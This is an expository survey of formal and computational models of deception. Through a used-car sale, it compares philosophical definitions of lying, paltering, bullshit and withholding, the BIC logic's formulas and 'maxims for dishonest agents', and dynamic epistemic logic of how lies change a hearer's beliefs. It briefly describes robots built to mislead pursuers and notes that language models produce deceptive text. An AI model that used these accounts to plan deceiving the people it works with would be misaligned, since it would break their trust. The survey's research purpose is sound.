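# Computational models of deception: lying, paltering and fraud in logic, analogy, cognitive architectures and language processing

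## What is deception, and what must a model of it represent?

Deception ordinarily means causing someone to hold a false belief. People deceive with false statements, true statements chosen to mislead, silence, and non-verbal signs, such as a wedding ring worn by someone unmarried. Philosophers since Augustine have argued over which of these acts are lies. Computer scientists, who came to the subject later, wanted a description exact enough for a program to produce deception, recognise it, or simulate people who face it.

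Four traditions have tried to model deception. In formal logic, researchers express what each party believes and intends as formulas. Models of analogy compare a new situation with remembered ones. Cognitive architectures are general computer models of human memory, learning and decision-making, in which researchers can simulate a particular task. Researchers who analyze language statistically look for measurable differences between honest and deceptive writing. Large language models now also produce deceptive text, though they aren't based on any of these models.

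### Ana, Ben and the car

Suppose Ana is selling Ben a used car. She believes its wheels are good and its gearbox is faulty, and she wants Ben to think the car is sound.

She can lie by telling him that the gearbox is fine. In *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008), James Mahon gives what he calls the traditional definition of lying, which has four conditions. The liar makes a statement, believes it is false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

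Ana can also palter, which means misleading someone with statements she believes are true. She tells Ben that a garage checked all four wheels last month and found them in excellent order. Ben infers that a seller so careful about wheels would have mentioned any serious fault, so her true statements lead him to believe, falsely, that there is none.

Ana can also bullshit, which in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense means speaking with indifference to how things really are. *A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) defines this indifference as neither believing nor disbelieving what one says. For example, Ana tells Ben that the brakes are fine, though she has never looked at them. A bullshitter need not intend the listener to believe anything in particular. The paper describes a financial consultant who charges by the hour and does not care whether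 the client comes to think that stocks are the best investment. It contrasts him with a salesperson on commission who knows nothing about the product but, like Ana, wants the customer to think well of it.

Finally, she can withhold information by not mentioning the gearbox.

To tell these acts apart, a model may have to track up to four things: what is true of the car, what Ana believes about it, what she intends Ben to believe, and what Ben ends up believing. Changing only one of them often changes how the act is classified.

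| What Ana does | What is true | What Ana believes | What she intends | What Ben comes to believe | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says the gearbox is fine | It is faulty | It is faulty | Ben thinks it fine | It is fine | A lie that deceives |
| Says the gearbox is fine, unaware of a repair | It is fine | It is faulty | Ben thinks it fine | It is fine | A lie that happens to be true |
| Says the gearbox is fine after Ben has heard it grind | It is faulty | It is faulty | Ben thinks it fine | It is faulty | A lie that fails to deceive |
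| Praises the wheels | Wheels good, gearbox faulty | Wheels good, gearbox faulty | Ben thinks the whole car sound | The whole car is sound | Deception without a lie |
| Says the brakes are fine, never having checked | They are worn | She has no opinion | Ben thinks them fine | They are fine | Bullshit; deception on some definitions |
| Says nothing about the gearbox | It is faulty | It is faulty | Ben does not learn of the fault | He goes on assuming that it works | Withholding; philosophers disagree on whether it deceives |

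The lie that happens to be true is the case that most often surprises people. Say that Ana's brother had the gearbox replaced last week and forgot to tell her. She has still lied, because the traditional definition turns on her belief and not on the state of the car. Mahon takes his example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade Gris is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that Gris is with his cousins. Gris has in fact moved to the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. Ibbieta lied, yet he deceived nobody about where Gris was. (He did leave them with a false belief about what he himself thought, and so does Ana.)

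The Oxford English Dictionary, however, makes falsity part of the meaning of "lie". *On the Logic of Lying* (van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, 2010) also began by requiring the liar's proposition to be false, but a later version (2012) followed Augustine and required only that the speaker believe it false. The choice affects how a lie detector is built, because the program needs access to the facts about gearboxes if lies must be false, but a model of Ana's beliefs if they need only be insincere.

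A lie can also fail. If Ben has driven the car and heard the gearbox grind, he will not believe Ana, but she has still lied to him. Philosophers call "deceive" an achievement verb because nobody has deceived Ben until he has the false belief. In the logic of Sakama and colleagues, whether a speaker lies, bullshits or withholds information depends on the speaker alone, while deception also requires that the dishonest act produce the intended belief.

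Deception does not require a lie, or even words. Ana could put thick oil in the gearbox so that it runs quietly during a test drive. She could let Ben overhear her telling a friend on the phone how well the gearbox has behaved; on the traditional definition, she does not lie to Ben, because she is not addressing him. If Ben distrusted her enough, she could even deceive him by telling the truth. Mahon retells a joke about two travellers. The first says, truthfully, that he is going to Pinsk. The second calls him a liar for saying Pinsk to suggest Minsk.

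### What counts as deceiving

The dictionary definition of deception, causing someone to believe what is false, is too broad. It would include a white object that looks red under a coloured lamp, and a person who passes on a mistake in good faith. Some philosophers accept this, but many hold that deception must be intentional. Mahon revises the definition several times, and two of the revisions matter most for computational work.

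The first, which he labels D1, is the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. The other, D2, comes from the philosopher Thomas Carson. It also requires the intention and the false belief, but the deceiver need only *not believe* the thing to be true.

Ana's remark about the brakes shows how D1 and D2 differ. Suppose the brakes are worn. Ana had no opinion about them, so she did not cause a belief that she took to be false, and under D1 she has not deceived Ben. Under D2 she has, because she got him to believe something that she did not believe herself. Fowler, Thieme and Licato prefer D2 in *Robotic Misdirection, For Good Causes*, which works out how a guard robot might mislead an intruder. They prefer it partly because it agrees with Sakama's logical treatment of deception. They also point out that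 D2 does not require an untrue statement, or any statement, since someone can deceive by placing a briefcase in a room.

Mahon is not persuaded by the cases that motivate D2, and his own definition requires the deceiver to know or truly believe that the belief is false. The deceiver must also bring about evidence on which the victim relies. A surgeon who implanted a belief in vampires by operating on someone's brain would therefore not deceive the patient, but the author of a fraudulent book about vampires would deceive its readers. By the same reasoning, a program that broke into another program's memory and overwrote an entry would be tampering with it, not deceiving it. Mahon's definition also covers a victim who already held the false belief. If Ben already believes that the gearbox works and Ana's assurances stop him from finding out that it doesn't, she has deceived him.

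Silence is harder to classify. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan count letting a person go on without a true belief as deception, and their broadest definition doesn't require the deceiver to intend it. Mahon objects that being ignorant is different from being mistaken, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. On his view, whether Ana's silence could deceive Ben depends largely on what Ben believed when he arrived. If he had never thought about the gearbox, her silence keeps him ignorant. If he assumed, as buyers do, that it worked, her silence leaves him mistaken, though whether merely leaving a mistake uncorrected counts as deception is also disputed.

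### Must a liar intend to deceive?

The traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive. Fallis (2010), in *Lying and Deception*, treats this as the standard view among philosophers and notes that several had recently rejected it.

In their best-known case, which comes from Carson, a student who cheated on an exam tells the dean that he did not. He knows that the dean knows and has no hope of being believed, but he denies it because the dean punishes only students who confess. Most people would say that the student lied. Carson's explanation is that the student guaranteed that his statement was true when it was not.

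Mahon's reply is strong because it uses Carson's own terms. If the dean already knows the truth, and the student knows that he knows, it is hard to see what the student could be guaranteeing, and without a guarantee the denial is not a lie under Carson's definition. Jennifer Lackey also defends the link between lying and deception, but loosens it: the student conceals information, which is deceptive even if he expects nobody to believe him. Andreas Stokke agrees with Carson that lying needs no intent to deceive, but drops the requirement of a guarantee. He says the liar proposes that the statement become common ground, something both parties accept for the purposes of the conversation. Mahon answers that people can accept a statement in that sense while openly pretending, which is less than asserting it.

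If the definition includes intent, a model must represent Ana's goals as well as her beliefs. Otherwise, it needs some account of what separates an assertion from a joke. Sakama and colleagues keep intent in the definition and represent it explicitly. The 2012 version of *On the Logic of Lying* also keeps it in the definition, but can leave it out of the model because it treats the speaker as an outside observer.

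### Beliefs about beliefs

Logicians write belief as an operator, B, with the agent's name as a subscript. If p stands for "the gearbox is sound", a for Ana and b for Ben, then B_b p means "Ben believes that the gearbox is sound". This formula can be true when p is false, which a model of deception must allow.

The position of "not" also changes the meaning. B_a ¬p means that Ana believes the gearbox is not sound, while ¬B_a p means only that she does not believe it is sound, which is also true if she has no opinion. D1 and D2 differ in the same way.

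Operators also nest. B_a B_b p means "Ana believes that Ben believes that the gearbox is sound", and Ana needs a belief of this kind to judge whether her lie has worked. Ben usually takes her word because he thinks she believes what she says, which is written B_b B_a p. Psychologists call the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend a theory of mind.

Machines can manage simple deceptions with very little theory of mind. In Nijholt, Arkin and colleagues' *Computational Deception and Noncooperation* (2012), the roboticist Ronald Arkin describes work for the US Navy on robots that mislead. One robot, playing hide and seek, checked whether it was in conflict with its pursuer, built a rough model of what the pursuer could do and perceive, and chose an action that would lead the pursuer to a wrong assessment. Arkin calls this a simplistic version of theory of mind. Another experiment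 copied squirrels, which visit empty food stores when a rival is nearby. In simulation, this tactic delayed the rival's discovery of the real stores, and Arkin's description doesn't require the robot to represent the rival's beliefs. He warns that deceptions lasting longer than a single encounter would need far more sophisticated models of the victim.

### Why AI researchers took up the subject

Deception has been part of artificial intelligence since Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a computer tries to convince a human judge that it is human. Nijholt points out that the judge also deceives, using trick questions to mislead the machine. Sakama and colleagues mention an experiment in which judges often took a machine's truthful answers for a double bluff and concluded that it was human.

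A more practical motive came from software agents, programs that act and negotiate for their owners. Designers of languages for such agents had borrowed from the philosophy of language the rule that whoever asserts something believes it. In one of these languages, Arcol, agents may make only sincere statements and may assume that others do the same. Sakama and colleagues quote a critic who observed that this makes Arcol unusable for electronic commerce and for negotiation of any kind.

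Defence and security gave researchers further reasons to model deception, and money to do it. Nijholt lists military robots that mislead an enemy, training simulations with uncooperative characters, and software that looks for suspicious behaviour in public places.

Researchers with these different interests met at the University of Maryland in July 2013, at a conference on computing and philosophy, to discuss what they called deceptive and counter-deceptive machines. They met again in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2015, at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The eleven papers listed in dblp's *AAAI Fall Symposia 2015* (2015) include ones by Kenneth Forbus on analogy, Sakama on the logic of deception, Joe Johnson on an agent for detecting fraud, and John Licato on a deception in the television series *Breaking Bad*.

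Micah Clark, Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord wrote the account of the second meeting in Ahmed, Bello and colleagues' *The 2015 AAAI Fall Symposium Series Reports* (2016). Participants appeared to agree unanimously that some deception is permissible, even desirable, in war and espionage, and that machines able to counter it would be very valuable. The closing panel debated whether a machine can deceive if deception necessarily violates a norm and machines cannot have obligations. Several talks addressed the more basic question of what deception is. Clark, Bello and Bringsjord wanted an answer that was both rigorous and computational, and they named the four approaches speakers had tried: analogy, formal logic, cognitive architectures and language processing. They were also struck by the "seemingly unlimited number of shades or subcategories" of deception, which include lying, paltering and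 fraud, as well as several shades of lying.

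## How does formal logic separate lies from other dishonesty?

Logicians have tried to define different kinds of dishonesty as combinations of a few attitudes. Sakama and colleagues did this with a logic called BIC, named after its operators for belief, intention and communication. BIC expresses Ana's lie about the gearbox, her remark about the brakes, her silence and her praise of the wheels as separate formulas, so one can prove which of these acts overlap and which exclude one another.

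### From knowledge to belief

BIC developed from a simpler proposal. In *Truth, Lies and Bullshit*, a 2009 workshop paper, Caminada wrote that people lie when they utter something they know to be false, and bullshit when they utter something they know neither to be true nor to be false. Neither definition mentions a hearer or requires an intention. Both also rely on knowledge, and people can only know what is true. Suppose again that Ana's brother has repaired the gearbox without telling her. She cannot know that it is faulty, because it isn't. By these definitions, her insincere "it's fine" is bullshit rather than a lie, even though she firmly believes the gearbox is faulty.

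Caminada's third category, which he called deception, is giving someone correct information that will probably lead them to a wrong conclusion. For example, you could lure a friend over for the weekend by telling him truthfully that the newspaper predicts good weather, while leaving out that the far more reliable television forecast predicts rain. Caminada observed that this depends on the victim's nonmonotonic reasoning, in which learning a new fact can make someone withdraw a conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, but withdraws that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. In classical logic, a missing fact can limit what a hearer concludes but can't lead them to a false conclusion.

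A year later, *A logical account of lying* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2010) used belief instead of knowledge and added both the hearer and the speaker's intention to the definition. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) checked three logical definitions of lying against the four conditions of the traditional definition, and also required that they count a lie as a lie even if it fails. Only the 2010 definition met all these requirements.

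In related work, Sakama and Caminada (2010) formalised Chisholm and Feehan's kinds of deception in *The Many Faces of Deception*, and Sakama (2011) formalised twelve philosophical definitions of lying in *Logical Definitions of Lying*. The full account of BIC followed in 2014.

### Possible worlds

A possible world is one complete way things could be. If we consider only whether the car's gearbox is sound (p) and whether its brakes are sound (q), there are four possible worlds, one for each combination of truth values for p and q.

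Ana is convinced that the gearbox is faulty but has no view on the brakes, so her beliefs rule out all but two of these worlds. The gearbox is faulty in both, and the brakes are sound in one and worn in the other. She believes whatever is true in every remaining world, so B_a ¬p is true. B_a q and B_a ¬q are both false because the brakes differ between the two worlds. The real world may be one that Ana has ruled out. If her brother has repaired the gearbox, for example, her belief that it is faulty is false.

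A full model also specifies, for each world, which worlds Ben has not ruled out there. B_a B_b p is true if, in every world Ana has not ruled out, Ben has ruled out all the worlds with a faulty gearbox.

The other two operators work the same way. I_a p means that p holds in every world compatible with what Ana intends, and C_ab p means that p holds in every world compatible with what she communicates to Ben. Communication includes gestures and documents as well as speech. Sakama and colleagues assume that the message arrives the moment she sends it.

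### The axioms

All three operators are consistent, so nobody believes, intends or communicates a contradiction. They are also closed under logical consequence. If Ana believes p and believes that p implies r, she believes r, and the same holds for what she intends and communicates.

Belief is also introspective. If Ana believes p, she believes that she believes it, and if she does not believe p, she believes that she does not believe it.

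Further axioms link the operators. Ana has correct beliefs about what she intends and what she communicates. She intends to communicate whatever she communicates, so she cannot reveal anything by accident. She also intends not to communicate whatever she does not communicate. This last axiom is hard to accept as a description of people, because it implies that if Ana has never told Ben the name of her first teacher, she means to keep it from him. It also prevents BIC from representing a seller who simply forgets to mention a scratch.

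### The definitions

In the formulas, σ stands for any sentence, ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". Sincere communication is the baseline:

SINC_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ

A communication is sincere if the speaker believes what she communicates, and *intentionally* sincere if she also intends the hearer to believe it (I_a B_b σ). Ana's report that a garage found the wheels in excellent order is sincere in both senses.

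**Lies.** Replacing her belief in the statement with a belief that it is false gives a lie:

LIE_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ

When Ana tells Ben that the gearbox is sound, σ is p. The formula doesn't depend on whether the gearbox is actually sound or on how Ben reacts. As in the traditional definition, a statement can therefore still be a lie if it turns out to be true or fails to deceive.

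A second kind of lie changes only the intention:

LIE^B_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b B_a σ

In this kind of lie, the speaker wants the hearer to think that she believes what she says. Sakama and colleagues use an example from Mahon, in which a crime boss discovers that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot hope that the agent will believe this, but he can hope that the agent will think *he* believes it. Ana does the same if she knows that Ben has heard the gearbox grind and tells him it is fine so that he will think she is ignorant rather than a cheat. Heidenreich criticised an earlier definition by Barry O'Neill for requiring only this intention, which BIC treats as enough for a separate kind of lie.

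Carson's student, who denies cheating to a dean who already knows he cheated, has neither intention, so he does not lie in BIC. But BIC has no axiom limiting people's intentions to what they think possible, so it would allow the boss to intend to convince the agent, which Mahon claims he cannot do.

**Lies with an objective.** People usually lie to bring about some further belief, φ:

O-LIE_ab(σ, φ) = I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b (σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

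Suppose Ana invents another buyer who is coming at four o'clock. She wants Ben to believe that he must decide now, does not think he believes it yet, and thinks he would infer it from the other buyer's visit. The formula does not require her to want him to believe in the buyer for its own sake. Sakama and colleagues give the example of a woman who tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove, when she only needs him to accept that she cannot talk.

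**Bullshit.** The speaker has no belief either way:

BS_ab(σ) = C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ

Adding I_a B_b σ makes it intentional bullshit. Ana's assurance about the brakes qualifies because she wants Ben to believe it. The consultant who charges by the hour satisfies only the formula without I_a B_b σ.

**Withholding information.** The speaker keeps back something she believes:

WI_ab(σ) = ¬C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a ¬B_b σ

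For Ana's silence, σ is ¬p, "the gearbox is faulty", and she need only intend that Ben does not come to believe it. A stricter 2010 version, which Heidenreich reproduces, required her to intend that he believe the gearbox is sound. The looser version also applies if she wants to keep him ignorant without giving him a false belief, and it applies to a householder who will not tell a burglar where the valuables are. Sakama and colleagues accept this, and follow Carson in holding that withholding information is immoral where there is a clear expectation, promise or professional obligation to inform. They add that BIC cannot express any of these.

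**Half-truths.** The speaker says something she believes so that the hearer will conclude something, δ, that she believes false:

HT_ab(σ, δ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b (σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

Let σ be Ana's report on the wheels and δ the claim that the gearbox is sound. The first three parts make the report intentionally sincere. The next two mean that Ana does not think Ben already believes the gearbox is sound, but thinks he would infer it from the wheels being good. She believes the gearbox is faulty, does not tell him, and intends him to conclude that it is sound. This is the logicians' nearest equivalent to paltering.

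A half-truth can also serve a further objective, which need not be false. In the paper's example, John truthfully tells his girlfriend Mary that he has a permanent job, but his employer is nearly bankrupt. He wants her to infer that his income is stable, which he does not believe, and therefore to marry him.

### What follows from the definitions

Some sentences can be true even though nobody can sincerely communicate them. The philosopher G. E. Moore's example has the form "p, and I do not believe p". It is true of Ana if the gearbox has been repaired without her knowledge. If she communicates it sincerely, she believes both that the gearbox is sound and that she does not believe it is sound. But since she believes it is sound, by introspection she also believes that she believes it. Her beliefs about what she believes then contradict each other, which violates the axiom of consistency.

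Introspection also makes it impossible to bullshit about one's own beliefs. Ana has no opinion about the brakes, so she believes that she has none. If she says "I believe the brakes are fine" and wants Ben to accept it, she is lying, because she believes the statement is false.

This makes the distinction between bullshit and lying less clear than it looks. Speech-act theorists often assume that asserting something also expresses a belief in it. BIC includes this only as an optional assumption. If one adopts it, "the brakes are fine" also communicates "I believe the brakes are fine", which Ana believes is false. If she wants Ben to think that she believes the brakes are fine, she is bullshitting about the brakes and also lying about what she believes.

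Every lie also withholds something the speaker believes, because it meets the three conditions for withholding. When Ana tells Ben that the gearbox is sound, she believes that it is faulty. She does not communicate that it is faulty, since nobody communicates a contradiction. And because she intends Ben to believe that it is sound, and his beliefs are consistent, she intends him not to believe that it is faulty. A half-truth withholds the truth about its false conclusion for the same reasons.

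Combining statements gives less obvious results. If Ana lies about the gearbox and is intentionally sincere about the wheels, then "the wheels and the gearbox are fine" is a lie. Two pieces of bullshit can also add up to a lie. Suppose the garage replaced either the brake pads or the tyres, but not both, and Ana has forgotten which. "The pads are new" and "the tyres are new" are each bullshit, but she believes they are not both true.

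When a speaker communicates something and intends the hearer to believe it, she is doing exactly one of three things. She is being intentionally sincere if she believes the statement, lying if she believes its opposite, and intentionally bullshitting if she believes neither.

Sakama and colleagues compare the categories on these and other properties, including whether agents who never intend to lose a belief they hold can direct the act at themselves.

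| Act | Statement made? | Speaker's belief about σ | Intention | Possible towards oneself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional sincerity | Yes | True | Hearer believes σ | Yes |
| Lie | Yes | False | Hearer believes σ, or believes that the speaker does | No |
| Bullshit | Yes | None either way | None required | Yes |
| Withholding | No | True | Hearer does not believe σ | No |
| Half-truth | Yes | True | Hearer believes σ and draws a false conclusion | No |

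### Maxims for dishonest agents

The philosopher Paul Grice described rules that speakers follow when they cooperate in conversation. They should not say things they believe are false or lack evidence for, and they should be as informative as the exchange requires. Lies and bullshit break the rules about truth and evidence, while withholding and half-truths break the rule about informativeness. Sakama and colleagues propose six rules that could still apply to a speaker who is not cooperating.

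Under the three rules on quantity, a speaker lies, bullshits and withholds information only as much as the objective requires. If "the gearbox is sound" is enough to sell the car, Ana should not add that it is also new. A larger lie is more likely to be discovered because it moves Ben's beliefs further from the facts, and it gives Ana more to keep consistent later. Half-truths have no such rule, because a longer half-truth gives the hearer more true information.

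The other three concern the choice of method. An agent should never lie if bullshit would do, never lie or bullshit if withholding would do, and never lie, bullshit or withhold if a half-truth would do. If agents kept to this order, catching one in some form of dishonesty would help show which other forms to expect. A lawyer might tell half-truths and withhold evidence but not bullshit or lie, so someone who catches her in a half-truth can perhaps still trust her not to lie. Someone caught lying might do any of the four.

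The preference for half-truths over silence is the most doubtful part of the ranking. According to a theorem in the same paper, anyone who tells a half-truth also withholds information. Ana would therefore keep quiet about the gearbox in either case, but under the maxim she should also make a misleading remark about the wheels. The justification given is that she at least says something true. Ben might prefer silence, because he would have asked about the gearbox if she had not distracted him.

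Sakama and colleagues call the maxims normative, but do not try to settle when dishonesty is justified. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, object that logical accounts of dishonesty have left out ethical theories, and build a program that evaluates statements under several of them. They test it on a simplified version of Sartre's *The Wall*, in which a prisoner lies twice about where his comrade is. He first names Madrid, which is false and protects his comrade, and then the cemetery, which turns out to be true. Both lies are permissible when judged by their expected consequences, but only the first is when judged by actual consequences. Under Kant's two duties, never to lie and never to enable a murder, neither lying nor telling the truth is permissible. The program does not represent an intention to deceive, and classifies any statement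 that conflicts with the speaker's beliefs as dishonest.

### Reasoners without limits

In BIC, agents believe every logical truth and everything that follows from their beliefs, which logicians call the problem of logical omniscience. The problem extends to communication, since an agent in BIC communicates everything her words entail, even if no one has worked it out.

This matters for a theory of deception because people often hide facts within information they disclose. Suppose Ana hands Ben forty pages of service records that together logically entail that the gearbox is faulty, expecting that he will never put them together. In BIC she has communicated the fault, so she cannot be withholding it. An agent in BIC also cannot mislead a victim with a fallacious proof, because every agent would see the mistake.

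Sakama and colleagues acknowledge both parts of this problem. They call omniscience a fundamental difficulty of possible-worlds semantics, leave it unsolved, and list it among the important limitations of their work.

The treatment of half-truths has a related weakness. In the 2010 definition, the deceiver expected the hearer to draw a conclusion unless the hearer believed otherwise, which kept some of Caminada's point about Tweety. The 2010 paper called this act deception, and according to Heidenreich, Sakama relabelled it half-truth in 2012. The later definition has only the plain conditional σ → δ, which no further information can defeat. If Ana truthfully added that the same garage refused to certify the rest of the car, a sensible buyer would stop inferring that the gearbox is sound. But in BIC, anyone who believes "if the wheels are excellent, the gearbox is sound" must also believe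 "if the wheels are excellent and the garage refused to certify the rest, the gearbox is sound".

Under Sakama and colleagues' definition, two half-truths with the same aim always combine into a third. They write that this does not always happen, because the hearer might not draw the conclusion from both together. Their reason is true of people, but the definition does not allow for it.

### Beliefs without degrees

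Ana might think the brakes are probably fine after glancing at them once. BIC can represent her only as believing they are fine or as having no belief either way, so it must classify her assurance to Ben as either fully sincere or bullshit.

Caminada's 2009 paper grades such cases by the arguments a speaker has available. In his example, Alex thinks that a bank is close to bankruptcy because of bad investments. Bob thinks so too, but has also heard that the finance minister promised to save it, and knows that the bank's debts are too large for the state to cover. Bob can defend his view against someone who mentions the minister's promise, and Alex cannot. Caminada concludes that Alex's claim is more bullshit than Bob's, although they say the same thing. By this standard, Ana's claim about the brakes would be less bullshit than the same claim from a seller who had never looked, and more bullshit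 than a mechanic's.

Heidenreich's objection is more practical: agent designers rarely use operators of this kind for belief, intention and communication. Someone therefore has to translate the definitions before a working program can apply them, and may lose precision in doing so. Later researchers did use the categories, including Panisson, Sarkadi and colleagues (2018) in *Lies, Bullshit, and Deception in Agent-Oriented Programming Languages*.

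### The missing hearer

Sakama and colleagues deliberately leave Ben's change of mind out of BIC, because they define each dishonest act only from the speaker's side. To represent deception, they sketch an extension with a causal arrow, in which LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ means that Ana's lie causes Ben to believe σ or to keep believing it. Parallel formulas cover deception by intentional bullshit, withholding and half-truth, but Sakama and colleagues don't develop the details of this extended logic.

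The lack of a before and an after also affects the maxims. In the formula for a lie with an objective, Ana does not believe that Ben already has the belief she wants to give him. The formal version of each maxim adds that she believes her lie will give it to him. But in BIC she also knows that she is telling the lie, so she must conclude that he already has the belief, which contradicts the first condition. A speaker who is sure her lie will work therefore cannot tell it, whether it is large or small, so the formal maxims hold trivially and never guide a choice. The plain English versions don't have this problem because readers assume that Ben does not have the belief yet but will once Ana has spoken.

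Sakama and colleagues note that a temporal or dynamic logic would better model how the hearer's beliefs change. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011) uses a dynamic logic for this purpose and leaves out the liar's intention in order to focus on how the lie affects the hearer.

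## What does a lie do to the hearer's beliefs?

Dynamic epistemic logic describes how a statement changes the hearer's beliefs, a step that BIC leaves out. Its models record who believes what, and a statement is an operation that turns one model into another. Logicians first used the logic for true announcements that everyone accepts. Hans van Ditmarsch's *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* extends it to people who lie to one another.

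### Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements

Suppose Ana announces p, "the gearbox is sound". The announcement is one of three operations, depending on what she believes beforehand (∨ means "or"):

- Truthful, written !_a p, if B_a p.
- Lying, written ¡_a p, if B_a ¬p.
- Bluffing, written ¡!_a p, if ¬(B_a p ∨ B_a ¬p).

"Truthful" here means sincere, so a truthful announcement can be false if Ana is mistaken. Bluffing is what BIC calls bullshit. Van Ditmarsch considered adding conditions to the definition of a lie, such as that the hearer does not already believe the opposite. He decided against it because we would still call a speaker a liar if she didn't know whether such a condition held.

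In BIC, Ana lies if she says "I believe the brakes are fine" without having an opinion about them. Van Ditmarsch would rather call this a bluff. He gives a procedure that removes a speaker's references to her own beliefs from her statements, which reduces Ana's to "the brakes are fine".

### One lie in two worlds

A simple model has two possible worlds, Sound and Faulty, and Faulty is the real one. Each agent has arrows from every world to the worlds that the agent has not ruled out there. Ana knows the state of the gearbox, so her arrow from each world leads only back to that world. Ben has no opinion about the gearbox, so his arrows lead from each world to both, but he believes that Ana knows.

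Ana now says that the gearbox is sound. The operation keeps all of Ana's arrows but deletes each of Ben's that leads to a world where Ana does not believe what she said. She believes p in Sound but not in Faulty, so Ben loses his arrows to Faulty. His only remaining arrow from the real world leads to Sound.

Ben therefore believes that the gearbox is sound. He also believes that Ana believes this, because she believes it in Sound. Ana still believes that the gearbox is faulty, and since Ben's only arrow from Faulty leads to Sound, she believes that her lie has worked.

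The world Faulty stays in the model. The older logic of true announcements deletes every world in which the announcement is false, which here would include the real one. *On the Logic of Lying* avoids the same problem by using two events. In the real event, the speaker believes the opposite of what she says, but the hearers consider only the other event possible, in which someone honestly states a truth.

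A model of Ana's lie has to include her as the speaker. If the model instead treated the lie as an outsider's false announcement that Ana believes the gearbox is sound, everyone in the model would accept it, including Ana. She would then believe her own lie while knowing that it is false, and her beliefs would become inconsistent.

Modelling a bluff requires more possible worlds. Suppose Ben knows neither whether the brakes are fine nor whether Ana has checked them, which gives four worlds. The brakes are actually worn, and Ana has not checked them. When she says that they are fine, Ben keeps only his arrows to the world in which they are fine and she has checked them. He now falsely believes that the brakes are fine and that Ana has checked them, while she remains as uncertain about the brakes as before.

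### What makes a lie work

Ben's arrows change in the same way whether Ana is truthful, lying or bluffing. Van Ditmarsch expresses this in axioms, of which the one for lies is

[¡_a p]B_b ψ ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b [!_a p]ψ)

Here ↔ means "if and only if", ψ is any sentence, and [¡_a p]ψ means that if Ana is in a position to lie that p, ψ holds after she does so. According to the axiom, after a lie Ben believes whatever he already thought would hold after an honest statement.

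Now let ψ be p itself. Talking does not repair gearboxes, so p is true after Ana's statement only if it was true before. [!_a p]p therefore reduces to B_a p → p, and the axiom becomes

[¡_a p]B_b p ↔ (B_a ¬p → B_b (B_a p → p))

Ana's lie convinces Ben if and only if he already believes "if Ana thinks the gearbox is sound, it is sound", as he does in the example with two worlds. If he suspected that she knew nothing about cars, he would come to believe only that *she* thinks the gearbox is sound. In this logic, even the most credulous hearer assumes that the speaker is sincere, but not that she is competent.

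### When Ben already believes the opposite

Suppose Ben has heard the gearbox grind and ruled out Sound, so his only arrow from Faulty leads back to Faulty. Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three ways Ben might respond to Ana's assurance.

**The credulous hearer** processes the statement as before. Ana does not believe p in Faulty, so Ben loses his last arrow. No world remains in which a sentence could be false, so he believes every sentence, including both that the gearbox is sound and that it is faulty. The problem also arises without a lie, when Ben is wrong and an honest seller corrects him.

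Van Ditmarsch compares such hearers to the characters in the film *The Invention of Lying*, who accept a claim, then its negation, then the claim again. Credulous Ben cannot do this, because the operation only deletes arrows. After the first contradiction, nothing anyone tells him can make his beliefs consistent again.

**The sceptical hearer** accepts a statement only if he does not already believe the opposite, so Ben still believes that the gearbox is faulty. He concludes that Ana is lying if he believes she knows the car, but if he thinks she may be misinformed, he allows that she could be sincere. Ana cannot tell just from having spoken whether he accepted what she said.

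A sceptic who rejects a lie can still change his beliefs about what other hearers believe. Suppose Ben's sister is with him and, as far as he knows, has no opinion about the gearbox. He rejects Ana's statement, but he now has to accept that his sister may believe it.

**The revising hearer** ranks the worlds by plausibility and believes what is true in the most plausible ones. For this Ben, the grinding makes Faulty more plausible than Sound without excluding Sound. He also ranks Ana's possible acts, with telling the truth most plausible, then bluffing, then lying. After she speaks, he compares two combinations, Sound with an honest statement and Faulty with a lie. The ranking of acts takes priority and the ranking of worlds only breaks ties, so Ben changes his mind and believes that the gearbox is sound.

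He still considers Faulty possible but less plausible, so later evidence can change his mind back. If he had seen the gearbox in pieces and ruled out Sound, the only possibility left would be Faulty combined with a lie, and he would conclude that Ana was lying.

| Ben's attitude | If he had no opinion | If he believed the gearbox faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes it is sound | Believes everything, including contradictions |
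| Sceptical | Believes it is sound | Still believes it is faulty |
| Revising | Believes it is sound | Believes it is sound, unless he had excluded that |

The revising hearer is the most flexible of the three, but he is far too easy to persuade. Because the ranking of acts takes priority, a single assurance from Ana outweighs any amount of grinding that leaves him less than certain. Van Ditmarsch lists the lack of degrees of confidence among the limitations of his logics. Hearers believe a lie completely or not at all, and hearing it again, or from someone else, does not strengthen the belief.

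A hearer who detects misinformation could ignore it or accept its negation. Chow (2020), in *Extending Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Express Misinformation*, proves that these two policies are equivalent in a logic with only two truth values. Chow's hearers detect misinformation because it contradicts what they already accept, so accepting its negation adds nothing to their beliefs.

### Lies about what people know

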